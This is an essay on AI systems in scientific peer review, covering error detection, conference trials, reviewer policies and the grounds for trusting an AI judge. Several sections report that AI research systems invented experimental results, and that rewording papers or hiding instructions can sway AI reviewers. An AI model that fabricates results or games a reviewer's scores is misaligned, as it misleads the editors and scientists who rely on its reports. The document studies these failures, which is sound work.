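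All the models are old, and current ones may do much better, since the best model in Rust's preprint found 96% of the errors planted in clinical trials. But Rust's team counted the errors a review mentioned, while Dycke and Gurevych measured whether an error made the whole review more critical. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it mentioned a fatal flaw but still gave the paper a good score.

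### Ten papers that passed

Papers by AI research agents are a more realistic test, because nobody has to plant the errors. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six automated research systems the topics of eight outstanding papers from ICML, the machine-learning conference. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. Three automated reviewers assessed the other 37 and accepted ten. Three human researchers then reviewed each of the ten, knowing that AI had written them.

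The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The results section of *MLReplicate* gives this figure as a share of all the human evaluations. The introduction gives it as a share of the accepted papers, but 59% of ten papers would be 5.9 papers. With about 30 reviews, this means at least six of the ten papers drew this complaint from at least one reviewer.

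Some of the faults were obvious. A paper by a system called AI Researcher still contained the placeholder "[Dataset Name]". It passed the automated review, but all its human reviewers recommended a strong reject.

Another system, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, so any experimental results in its papers were invented. Yet the human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate for any system. The sample is small, but this suggests that people also miss fabrications in fluent text.

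These papers got through even though *MLReplicate* used three AI reviewers. Across the ten papers, the AI reviewers' soundness scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, although the correlation for overall ratings was only 0.29. The AI reviewers may have ranked the papers sensibly for soundness but accepted them too readily. Ten papers are too few to be sure, and since no human reviewed the 27 rejected papers, we can't tell whether any of those deserved to pass. The systems that wrote the papers also used models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o.

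### The same results, differently told

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on human-written papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR submissions, which ranged from very poor to very good. Each rewrite changed one feature of the presentation, such as how boldly the paper claimed to be new or how much it stressed its favourable comparisons, and was supposed to keep the methods, results and meaning unchanged. Five models then scored the originals and the rewrites.

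The way a paper presented its evidence and novelty affected its score most. Stressing the paper's favourable comparisons raised the overall score by an average of 0.29 points, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. These changes are small, but they can decide a borderline case. The way a paper framed its evidence changed the probability of a "weak accept" by an average of 13 percentage points.

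Stricter instructions and stronger models did not reliably help. Li and colleagues told the reviewers to be stricter, which lowered scores by an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Using a stronger model helped with GPT-5.5, whose scores hardly changed on average for the toned-down versions, but not with Claude Sonnet 5, whose scores fell by about a third of a point.

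A reviewer may be right to respond to presentation, since a paper that points out its most important comparison is easier to assess. Some rewrites may also have changed the meaning slightly, because the automatic checks covered only things like citations, labels and code. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports the more worrying result that automatically rewriting each of 60 ICLR papers once raised their AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some of those rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so a paper's score could rise even as the paper became less sound.

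Presentation sways people too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of 230 sources, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, that experts often preferred papers revised by APRES, a system that aims to improve only the presentation. But authors can't try out twenty versions of a paper on a human referee, as they can on an AI. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that such manipulation strongly influenced every system it tested.

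### When authors run the reviewer first

Authors can get an AI review in minutes, so many will want one before they submit. Suppose a journal relies on an AI reviewer that anyone can use. An author runs it on a draft, and it flags the lack of a control group. The author can spend months running the control or an afternoon rewriting the discussion. If the reviewer no longer flags the problem after the rewrite, the author moves on to the next one and submits the paper once no flags are left. When the journal runs the same reviewer, it gets a clean review too, but can't tell from it whether the author fixed the experiment or only reworded the paper.

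Suppose an AI reviewer reads 200 papers, half of them seriously flawed, and objects to 60 of the flawed papers and 10 of the sound ones. If authors run the reviewer before submitting, they revise those 70 papers until it approves, but correct the flaw in only some of the 60. The reviewer then approves all 200 papers, including flawed ones it had originally objected to.

| Who runs the reviewer | Flawed papers among the 200 submitted | Papers approved | Flawed papers among those approved |
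|---|---|---|---|
| The journal only | 100 (50%) | 130 | 40 (31%) |
| Authors first, correcting 40 of the 60 flaws | 60 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Authors first, correcting 10 of the 60 flaws | 90 (45%) | 200 | 90 (45%) |

When only the journal runs the reviewer, approval lowers the chance that a paper is flawed from 50% to 31%. When authors run it first, every paper gets approved, so approval doesn't change the chance. The outcome in the second row is still good for science, since authors have corrected 40 papers and the journal no longer rejects ten sound ones. The reviewer achieved this by advising authors, but the journal can no longer use it to screen out flawed papers.

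The number of flaws authors would correct depends partly on the tools they use. In Wang and colleagues' ReviseBench test, AI agents had to answer reviewers' criticisms of 12 ICLR papers with new writing, code and experiments. Their revisions were much worse than the human authors' final versions, and some contained incomplete experiments or made-up results. If AI is better at rewording a paper than at doing the missing work, authors who leave revision to an agent will tend to end up in the third row.

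Some evidence suggests that this kind of revision works. Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly changed its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and some criticisms weakened or disappeared even though the underlying limitations remained.

However, Li and colleagues found that the gains shrank after the second rewrite, and that using a reviewer's comments was not consistently better than rewriting without them. Review Arcade, another experiment in the survey, found that repeated revision did not consistently improve a paper's evaluation. Wang and colleagues say there is still little evidence that manipulation of AI reviewers has changed conferences' actual decisions. The full sequence, from private revision to a worthless score, is plausible, but nobody has yet observed all of it.

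A journal could keep its model and instructions secret so that authors couldn't practise on the same reviewer. Wang and colleagues think this makes fooling the reviewer harder but still possible, because models share preferences, and a revision that raises one model's score often raises another's. Using several models has the same weakness, since AI reviewers' criticisms overlap much more than those of human reviewers. A journal could test its secret reviewer on papers that authors had revised with public models, to see whether it still gave the unsound ones lower scores.

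### AI that reviews its own research

In some projects the same system writes the paper and reviews it. The best known is the AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. An Automated Reviewer then produces five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

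Yamada and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on real ICLR papers from 2025, which appeared after its model's training had ended, and compared it with the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| | Automated Reviewer | Human committees |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

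The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. But it errs toward accepting papers, while people err toward rejecting them. Even after combining five reviews, it would accept more than half of the papers that the conference turned down. The comparison is rough, because the papers came from different conferences and a conference's decision is not a direct measure of soundness. Still, a lenient reviewer is a poor choice for checking the quality of an AI system's own papers.

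The team used the Automated Reviewer's scores to argue that the AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do. That may well be true, but newer models also write more persuasively, and a reviewer that responds to presentation would give higher scores even if the research had not improved. Only a check independent of the Automated Reviewer can distinguish between these explanations.

To get an outside check, the team selected three manuscripts from a larger number and submitted them to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent. The human reviewers did not know which submissions came from AI. One of the three scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

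*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues (2025), which found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the system's seven manuscripts. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM reviewers gave papers from another system, Agent Laboratory, an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

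Invented numbers are easier to catch when the reviewer can see how the authors got them. In an audit by Luo and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, accuracy in detecting hidden faults in AI-written research rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the code and records of the work. Rerunning the code is a stronger check, but Salunkhe and colleagues found that the best of four AI agents could reproduce only 41% of papers even when the authors had released everything the agent needed. The study left out several leading models, so the best current agents may do better.

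### How a whole field could get stuck

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when many authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors either write to get accepted or do exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers either assess a paper carefully or go by quick signs of quality. People and AI systems can do any of these. Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whichever approach benefits them more.

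Let x be the share of authors who write to get accepted and y the share of reviews that are quick. An author gains an extra α + βy from writing to get accepted, which increases as quick reviews spread. A reviewer gains an extra γ + κx from reviewing quickly. This gain increases as authors who write to get accepted produce more papers, because a heavier workload makes the time saved more valuable.

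Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of writing to get accepted is −2 + 5y and the benefit of quick reviewing is −3 + 5x, where y is the share of reviews that are quick and x is the share of authors who write to get accepted. The first benefit is positive when y is above 40%, and the second when x is above 60%. If a field starts with 70% of authors writing to get accepted and 50% of reviews quick, both shares rise until exploratory research and careful review disappear. If it starts with 50% and 30%, both shares fall to zero. The rules and rewards are the same in both cases, so a field can get stuck in the bad outcome even though most of its members would prefer the good one. An author who switches to exploratory research alone will lose out when reviews are quick, and a reviewer who switches to careful review alone will spend hours on it without reward.

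In the model, temporary help can also have a lasting effect. A conference could pay for careful reviews or audit them for a few years, and once the shares had fallen far enough, the ordinary rewards would be enough without that help. But Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration instead of measuring them, and they present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast.

The result also depends on careful review taking much longer than quick review. If AI made careful review almost as fast, reviewers would save little time by rushing. In the model, careful review would then be the better choice for reviewers however many authors wrote to get accepted, and the bad outcome would no longer be stable. Stronger AI could therefore move a field out of the bad outcome as well as into it. So far, though, the evidence Wang and colleagues collected suggests that AI has made papers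 much easier to produce than to check for correctness.

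## How is AI judgement being combined with human peer review?

Conference organisers and journal editors have started using AI reviewers despite these weaknesses, mainly because they have too many papers to review. ICLR and ICML together received 44,180 submissions in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to figures collected in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). In most of the announced arrangements, the AI advises the people who make the decisions, but its influence varies a good deal.

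| Where | What the AI did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Sent authors private comments before they submitted | Human reviewers and chairs, who never saw the comments |
| AAAI-26 | Added one labelled review, without a score, to every paper | Human chairs, who saw it beside the human reviews |
| *NEJM AI*, 2025 | Reviewed selected papers together with people, within seven days | The journal's editors |
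| Agents4Science 2025 | Scored every paper and stopped those with low scores | The AI reviewers for 174 papers, the organisers for the other 79 |

### Comments that only the authors see

In January 2026, Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers that authors were about to submit to ICML. An earlier version had checked proofs for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Authors usually got their comments within half an hour, and nobody else could see them.

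The simplest way to find more errors is to run a model on the same paper many times, but each run also adds false alarms. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. After ten runs, the author has about 100 issues to check in the hope of finding the one that matters. Google's tool instead divides the paper into sections and uses more computing on the difficult ones. A final model then merges the comments and searches the web to catch any that rely on papers or theorems that don't exist.

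Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and the full tool found 26. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for this test, so the test doesn't show how much output an author would have had to read to find the real errors.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, the conference's own account by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 35.4% of surveyed authors whose papers contained theory said the tool had found a gap that took more than an hour to fix. This result is often misreported as serious theoretical errors in 35% of all papers. The conference counts 869 responses and says that 73.3% of authors found the comments very or mostly helpful, while Google's paper counts 733 and puts that figure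 at 90.7%. The responses cover at most a fifth of the papers, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer.

The best evidence in the survey is that 31% of authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the comments. Few people would do that just before a deadline for a criticism they thought was wrong. However, only 64.8% of the respondents in Google's paper said the comments were mostly or entirely factual.

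NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered authors the same tool, and NeurIPS also keeps the comments out of its review process. Private comments can still affect the decision indirectly. Jayaram and colleagues point out that if authors fix the obvious faults, a weak paper looks stronger and human reviewers have to work harder to see what is wrong with it.

### An AI review beside the human ones

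AAAI, another large AI conference, showed AI-written reviews to the people who decide which papers to accept. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one review labelled as AI-written, as well as at least two from people. The system assessed a paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It wrote all the reviews in less than a day. They cost under $1 per paper, covered by credits OpenAI donated.

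The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers. But the chairs could read them before the first round of rejections, and only authors whose papers survived that round could reply to point out false criticisms.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. They were rated worse for emphasising minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors (by 0.22). Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

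Only 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This suggests the AI's role remained advisory, but people often don't notice what has influenced them. Every paper had an AI review, so the organisers couldn't compare decisions made with and without one. If they had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of the papers, they could have seen whether it changed which papers were accepted.

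### Faster decisions and first cuts

Biomedical journals typically take 70 to 558 days to publish a submitted paper, according to a review cited in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues. In November 2025 the editors of *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described a fast track that combines human and AI reviews and finishes within seven days. The newsletter Scalene (2025) reports that the fast track is open only to selected papers, and that the editors published their prompts and the models' responses.

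Speed is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the decisions are right. A short deadline may also give the AI more influence than the editors intend. If the AI and a human reviewer disagree about a statistical method, an editor with two days left may have to pick a side because there is no time to ask a third person.

At Agents4Science, an experimental online conference held in October 2025, AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers based on both kinds of review.

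The AI reviewers rejected the other 174 papers before any human expert had reviewed them. The three models had very different standards, with average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini. On the 79 papers with a human score, GPT-5 differed from the human by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their favourable results.

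The organisers could check the AI reviewers' acceptances against human opinion, but not their rejections. Sending twenty of the 174 rejected papers to experts would have given a first estimate of how many good papers the AI had missed. The missing check hardly matters for an experimental conference, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that ICLR used LLMs to screen papers before review in 2026, and that conferences seldom disclose this kind of automation.

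### Reviews that a chatbot wrote

Many reviewers use AI on their own initiative. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported that 53% of reviewers used AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). A 2025 survey of physical scientists by IOP Publishing found a lower figure of 32%.

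These surveys count any use of AI, including correcting the English of a finished review, and some of that use was open and permitted. Software that detects AI-written text gives a better measure of whether the reviewer or an AI formed the opinion. One detector classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. At the management journal *Organization Science*, nearly 40% of reviews now contain some AI-generated text, according to an analysis by Lamar Pierce that Scalene (2026) summarises. Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated and sometimes miss AI-generated text. They also can't detect when a reviewer asks a chatbot for its opinion and rewrites the answer.

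At least 8,015 of the 19,490 ICLR papers had both a review that the detector classed as AI-generated and one that it did not. For these papers, one of about four reviews came from an AI, although the conference had never chosen to use AI reviewers. Such reviews seem to have some effect on acceptance. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. They found that, among similar papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

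Editors can also overestimate how many independent opinions they have. If two reviewers paste the same manuscript into the same chatbot, they may submit nearly identical reviews. The author will probably notice, but a busy editor may think two experts agree. Labelling AI reviews, as AAAI does, at least lets the editor discount the repetition. AI now partly determines which papers conferences accept, because reviewers short of time have privately chosen to use it thousands of times.

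### Rules that contradict each other

Most journals and conferences still forbade reviewers to rely on AI in late 2025, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. The rules have since become more detailed, but no more consistent from one venue to another.

ICML tried two policies on LLM use by reviewers in 2026. Reviewers under the strict policy could not use LLMs. Under the permissive one, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026), they could use an LLM to understand the paper and polish their prose, but could not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it suggest points for the review or write it. Authors could insist on the strict policy. To enforce it, the organisers put hidden marks in the PDFs that showed up in a review if the reviewer had given the file to an LLM. They found that about 1% of reviews broke the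 rule, which the reviewers had agreed to follow, and rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. ICML forbids authors to hide instructions that would influence an AI reviewer, but doesn't penalise hidden text meant only to detect one.

ICLR 2026 allowed LLMs in review writing, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, but Jayaram and colleagues describe the conference's fully AI-generated reviews as violations. Both may be right, because ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and take responsibility for the result. Reviewers could therefore use an LLM if they disclosed it and checked its output, but could not secretly paste in a chatbot's answer.

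Medical journals take much of their guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In January 2026 the committee added a section on AI to its recommendations for reviewers and authors, according to the blog Journal Metrics. Elsevier told reviewers in 2023 not to use generative AI to assess manuscripts, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues list it, along with Springer Nature and Wiley, among the publishers testing AI to screen manuscripts.

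The US National Institutes of Health has barred its reviewers since 2023 from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, introduced a similar ban in 2024. But in 2025 it gave researchers data from nearly 2,000 applications to test whether AI can predict reviewers' scores and funding recommendations, Scalene reports.

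arXiv has no referees, so its rules concern authors, such as the bans for unchecked AI output and the limit on submissions. Since October 2025, however, its computer science section has accepted survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. arXiv made this change largely because AI had made such papers easy to produce, so it now depends on reviews that AI may have written.

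The rules conflict partly because they serve different purposes. One purpose is confidentiality, since a reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper or grant application may be giving it to a company. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer solves that problem, and ICML's permissive policy accepts services that protect privacy. The other purpose is to ensure that a person forms the opinion, which better privacy doesn't do. When a rule's purpose isn't stated, honest reviewers have to guess whether a private model is allowed.

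### What people do with an AI's opinion

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they could have seen that it was wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

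The effect could be weaker in peer review, because reviewing a paper takes hours rather than minutes and reviewers have to give reasons. It could also be stronger, because checking a criticism is tedious and a tired reviewer can copy it instead. Jayaram and colleagues also suggest that reviewers who secretly used AI might defend its false criticisms when the author objects, because backing down would reveal that they hadn't checked.

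The way people combine AI and human review can matter more than how good either is. For example, an AI might notice the flaw in 60% of seriously flawed papers, and two human reviewers might each notice it in 30%. If they work independently, all three would miss the flaw in about four out of 20 such papers. If the two people read the AI's review first and look no further, all three would miss it in eight, and the editor would still see three reviewers in agreement.

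One precaution is to have people write their reviews before they see the AI's, as the experts at Agents4Science did. Another is to have the AI comment on the human review instead of the paper. ICLR tried this in 2025, in a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews. The AI suggested changes, such as making a vague criticism more specific. Wang and colleagues stress that it did not write reviews, change scores or take part in decisions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that raters who didn't know which version was which thought the revisions had improved the reviews.

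This trial is the best evidence so far that AI can improve human reviewing without replacing it. A reviewer who has to make a criticism more specific must go back to the paper. But the trial assessed the quality of the reviews, not whether their criticisms were correct, and a specific, well-written criticism can still be wrong.

Two conferences ran further experiments in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an LLM they could use as they liked, or with an LLM that guided them through set steps. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, then rated the reviews without knowing which group each reviewer was in. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had answered the human reviewers. It asked them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews were. EMNLP did not use AI in its decisions.

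The NeurIPS design can show whether help from an LLM makes reviews look better to an experienced reader. To find out whether reviewers stop reading, the organisers would also have to plant errors in some papers, including errors that the LLM misses. If reviewers with an LLM caught fewer of those errors than reviewers without one, they would be relying on the LLM in place of their own judgement.

### The case against AI reviews

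*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that current AI systems should not write reviews, because reviewing needs a variety of opinions and must be hard to manipulate. An automatic rewrite, for about $0.25 per paper, raises the scores AI reviewers give. To test variety, the researchers had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews were in meaning, where 1 means identical. Two AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers averaged 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

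The simulation exaggerates the difference somewhat, because all the AI reviewers had the same instructions. In the real ICLR reviews, where reviewers used AI in their own ways, the similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

The researchers also checked which reviews better predicted the conference's decisions by comparing pairs of accepted and rejected papers. The accepted paper had the higher average score in 82% of pairs using the human reviewers' scores, and in 71% using the scores from AI-generated reviews. The difference may not be due to better human judgement, since the chairs may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, and reviewers who let a chatbot do their work probably also contributed less to the discussion.

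Variety among reviews also matters more for some questions than for others. If a proof has a gap, every reviewer should mention it, and three identical reviews that mention it are better than three different ones that miss it. But whether a result is interesting has no single right answer, and a conference that selects papers by only one taste will lose good ones. So the need for variety is a strong argument against letting AI scores decide which papers are worth publishing, and a weaker one against using AI to look for errors.

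The recommendations are narrower than the title suggests. They allow AI for tasks that people can easily check, such as finding invented references. Before using AI for anything that influences acceptance, organisers should try to manipulate the system, measure its false alarms, and publish the prompts and model versions. Reviewers are divided. In one survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers opposed official AI-generated reviews, while 61.5% of the AAAI respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future.

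### An editor, an AI review and the author's reply

King and Worthington propose that the editor decide based on the paper, an AI review and the author's reply, without routine human reviews. The decision could take only days, and authors would have a chance to reply, which those rejected in AAAI's first round lacked.

The reply works well against false alarms, but it doesn't help with flaws that the AI missed. Authors may not know about such a flaw, and if they do, they have little reason to mention it. For eight of the 20 flawed papers in the example, the editor would get a dossier with no hint of the flaw.

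Dropping the AI and keeping the two human reviewers would be slightly worse, since they would miss about ten. All three together would miss only four, so on those assumptions the dossier is a reasonable choice for a journal only if it can't find reviewers. A journal that adopted it could also send a random tenth of its papers to human reviewers, so the editor could see what kinds of flaw the dossiers leave out and whether the share of flaws left out was growing as authors learned to write for the AI.

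The plan also relies on editors being willing to disagree with the AI. An editor who rejects its advice has to explain why to an author who has a favourable review, while an editor who follows it doesn't have to explain anything. Editors might find it easier to disagree if they read the paper and wrote down a provisional decision before opening the AI review, but that would use up much of the time the dossier is supposed to save.

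### Machines verify, people judge significance

Several editors and conference chairs expect AI systems and human reviewers to divide the work. Kohane, of *NEJM AI*, thinks that checks of accuracy and reproducibility, which only a few enthusiasts now carry out, will become routine for every paper. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) describes two versions of 2036. In the good one, AI systems verify analyses and reproduce results, and reviews involving a person concentrate on what the findings mean. In the bad one, AI systems review papers that AI systems wrote, nobody reads the papers or the reviews, and the volume keeps growing while confidence falls.

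Dougherty and Kiesler ask whether a journal would still need several reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert judged significance. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggests that it would. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects personal taste. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces that share to about a quarter. If machines took over the checking, journals should use the time saved to get more people's opinions of a paper's importance.

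The boundary between the two tasks is also unclear. An AI can report correctly that a trial lost 8% of its patients, that the authors didn't share their code, and that one table has a wrong total. Somebody then has to decide whether any of this undermines the conclusion, which depends on the field, the size of the effect and what happened to the missing patients. AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues, so for now a person should make this decision. But that person needs to understand the methods in some detail, and will have to repeat part of the verification.

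Dividing review between AI and humans works best for checks with a definite result, such as verifying a proof in Lean, rerunning the code or searching for a cited paper. It works less well for studies whose methods are disputed. Similarly, in a *Nature* article that Scalene summarises, Giorgio Gilestro argues that AI can help to validate routine work, but he thinks it can't recognise work that makes a field question its principles. An editor would have to know which kind a paper was before choosing who should review it.

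Jayaram and colleagues also consider removing human reviewers altogether, at least where little depends on the outcome. They imagine a server like arXiv that hosts only papers an AI has vetted over several rounds, with replies from the authors. Papers that survived many rounds would get a high confidence rating. This would count for more than an ordinary preprint but less than publication in a human-reviewed journal. Authors would surely learn to write for the AI, so a high rating might partly reflect persistence. But every paper and its rating would be public, so other researchers could count how many highly rated papers later turned out to be wrong.

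## Who would control an AI judge, and when could its verdicts be trusted?

Most people already accept a lot of science they could not check. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies, and fewer could find a mistake in them. If it is reasonable to form beliefs this way, relying on an AI judge might be reasonable too, provided people have equally good grounds for trusting it.

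The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson has good reason to think so. He argued that the layperson then has good reason to believe it too, even without understanding the expert's reasons. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because people who insisted on checking everything themselves would know much less.

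Hardwig argued in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) that trust in an expert depends on the expert's honesty and care as well as competence. These qualities all belong to one person when the expert is human, but an AI judge's competence belongs to a model, and a company decides how to train that model, what instructions to give it and when to replace it. A layperson therefore needs grounds for trusting the company as well as the model.

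### How a novice can choose between experts

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

A novice who can't follow the technical arguments may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman accepted this as evidence but warned that it may reflect only skill in debate. Having an answer to every objection is even weaker evidence when the expert is an LLM, because an LLM can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, as ChatGPT did for Allan Brooks, the recruiter who thought he had broken the world's encryption.

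Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the other experts would have noticed a mistake. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to the guru's own word. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four, and approvals from three independent reviewers multiply them by 64. But if the three reviewers are copies of one model and always agree, their approvals together multiply the odds by only four. Models from different companies are somewhere in between, and their overlapping criticisms suggest that they are less independent than human reviewers.

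Credentials work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with a doctorate in mathematics can usually tell a real proof from a fake one. The equivalent for an AI model is its score on a test, but a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. GPT-5.4, for instance, got a nearly perfect score on the US mathematical olympiad but produced supposed proofs of most of the false statements in BrokenArXiv.

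An expert's interests can also be a reason to doubt their verdict. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who pioneered the randomised experiment, denied in the 1950s that researchers had shown that smoking causes lung cancer, while the tobacco industry was paying him as a consultant. His objections could still have been right, but a layperson who knew about the payments had good reason to ask somebody else. An AI company has interests too, and a layperson is unlikely to be able to tell how they affect a particular verdict.

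Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence, because a novice can check the result without following the reasoning. In his example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse in a certain town on a certain day. People there without training couldn't confirm the prediction in advance, but they can see whether the eclipse happens. A track record also reflects the problems that undermine the other evidence. If a judge flatters authors, shares its errors with other models or favours its developer, some of its verdicts will be wrong, and a thorough enough record will include them.

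Biologists already trust one AI system on this basis. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. Nobody can follow in detail how the network arrives at a shape, but biologists use its predictions every day, partly because it estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is.

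### What the record has to contain

CASP works because teams submit their answers before they can know the correct ones. An AI judge likewise needs to give its verdicts before the answer is known. Somebody other than its developer should record every verdict, including any that turn out to be wrong, along with the date, the model version and the instructions it was given.

The verdicts should also be probabilities, since "sound" and "unsound" hide how sure the judge is. A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims that it gives a 90% chance turn out to be true, about 70% of those that it gives 70%, and so on. Here is the record of a hypothetical judge on 900 claims that researchers later settled:

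| Chance the judge gave | Claims | Turned out true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 30% | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| 10% | 100 | 31 | 31% |

This judge's probability estimates are reliable for claims it rates as likely to be true but much too low for claims it rates as unlikely. Nearly a third of the claims it gave a 10% chance were true. Relying too heavily on expert opinion might well produce this pattern, and an editor who used the judge to reject papers would need to know about it.

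Even the top row could be misleading. Suppose 200 of its 300 claims came from materials science, where 190 were true, and 100 from nutrition, where 80 were true. The judge was then right 95% of the time in materials science and 80% in nutrition, although the combined figure is exactly 90%. A nutrition journal would need the 80% figure, so results have to be available by field, and preferably by type of claim.

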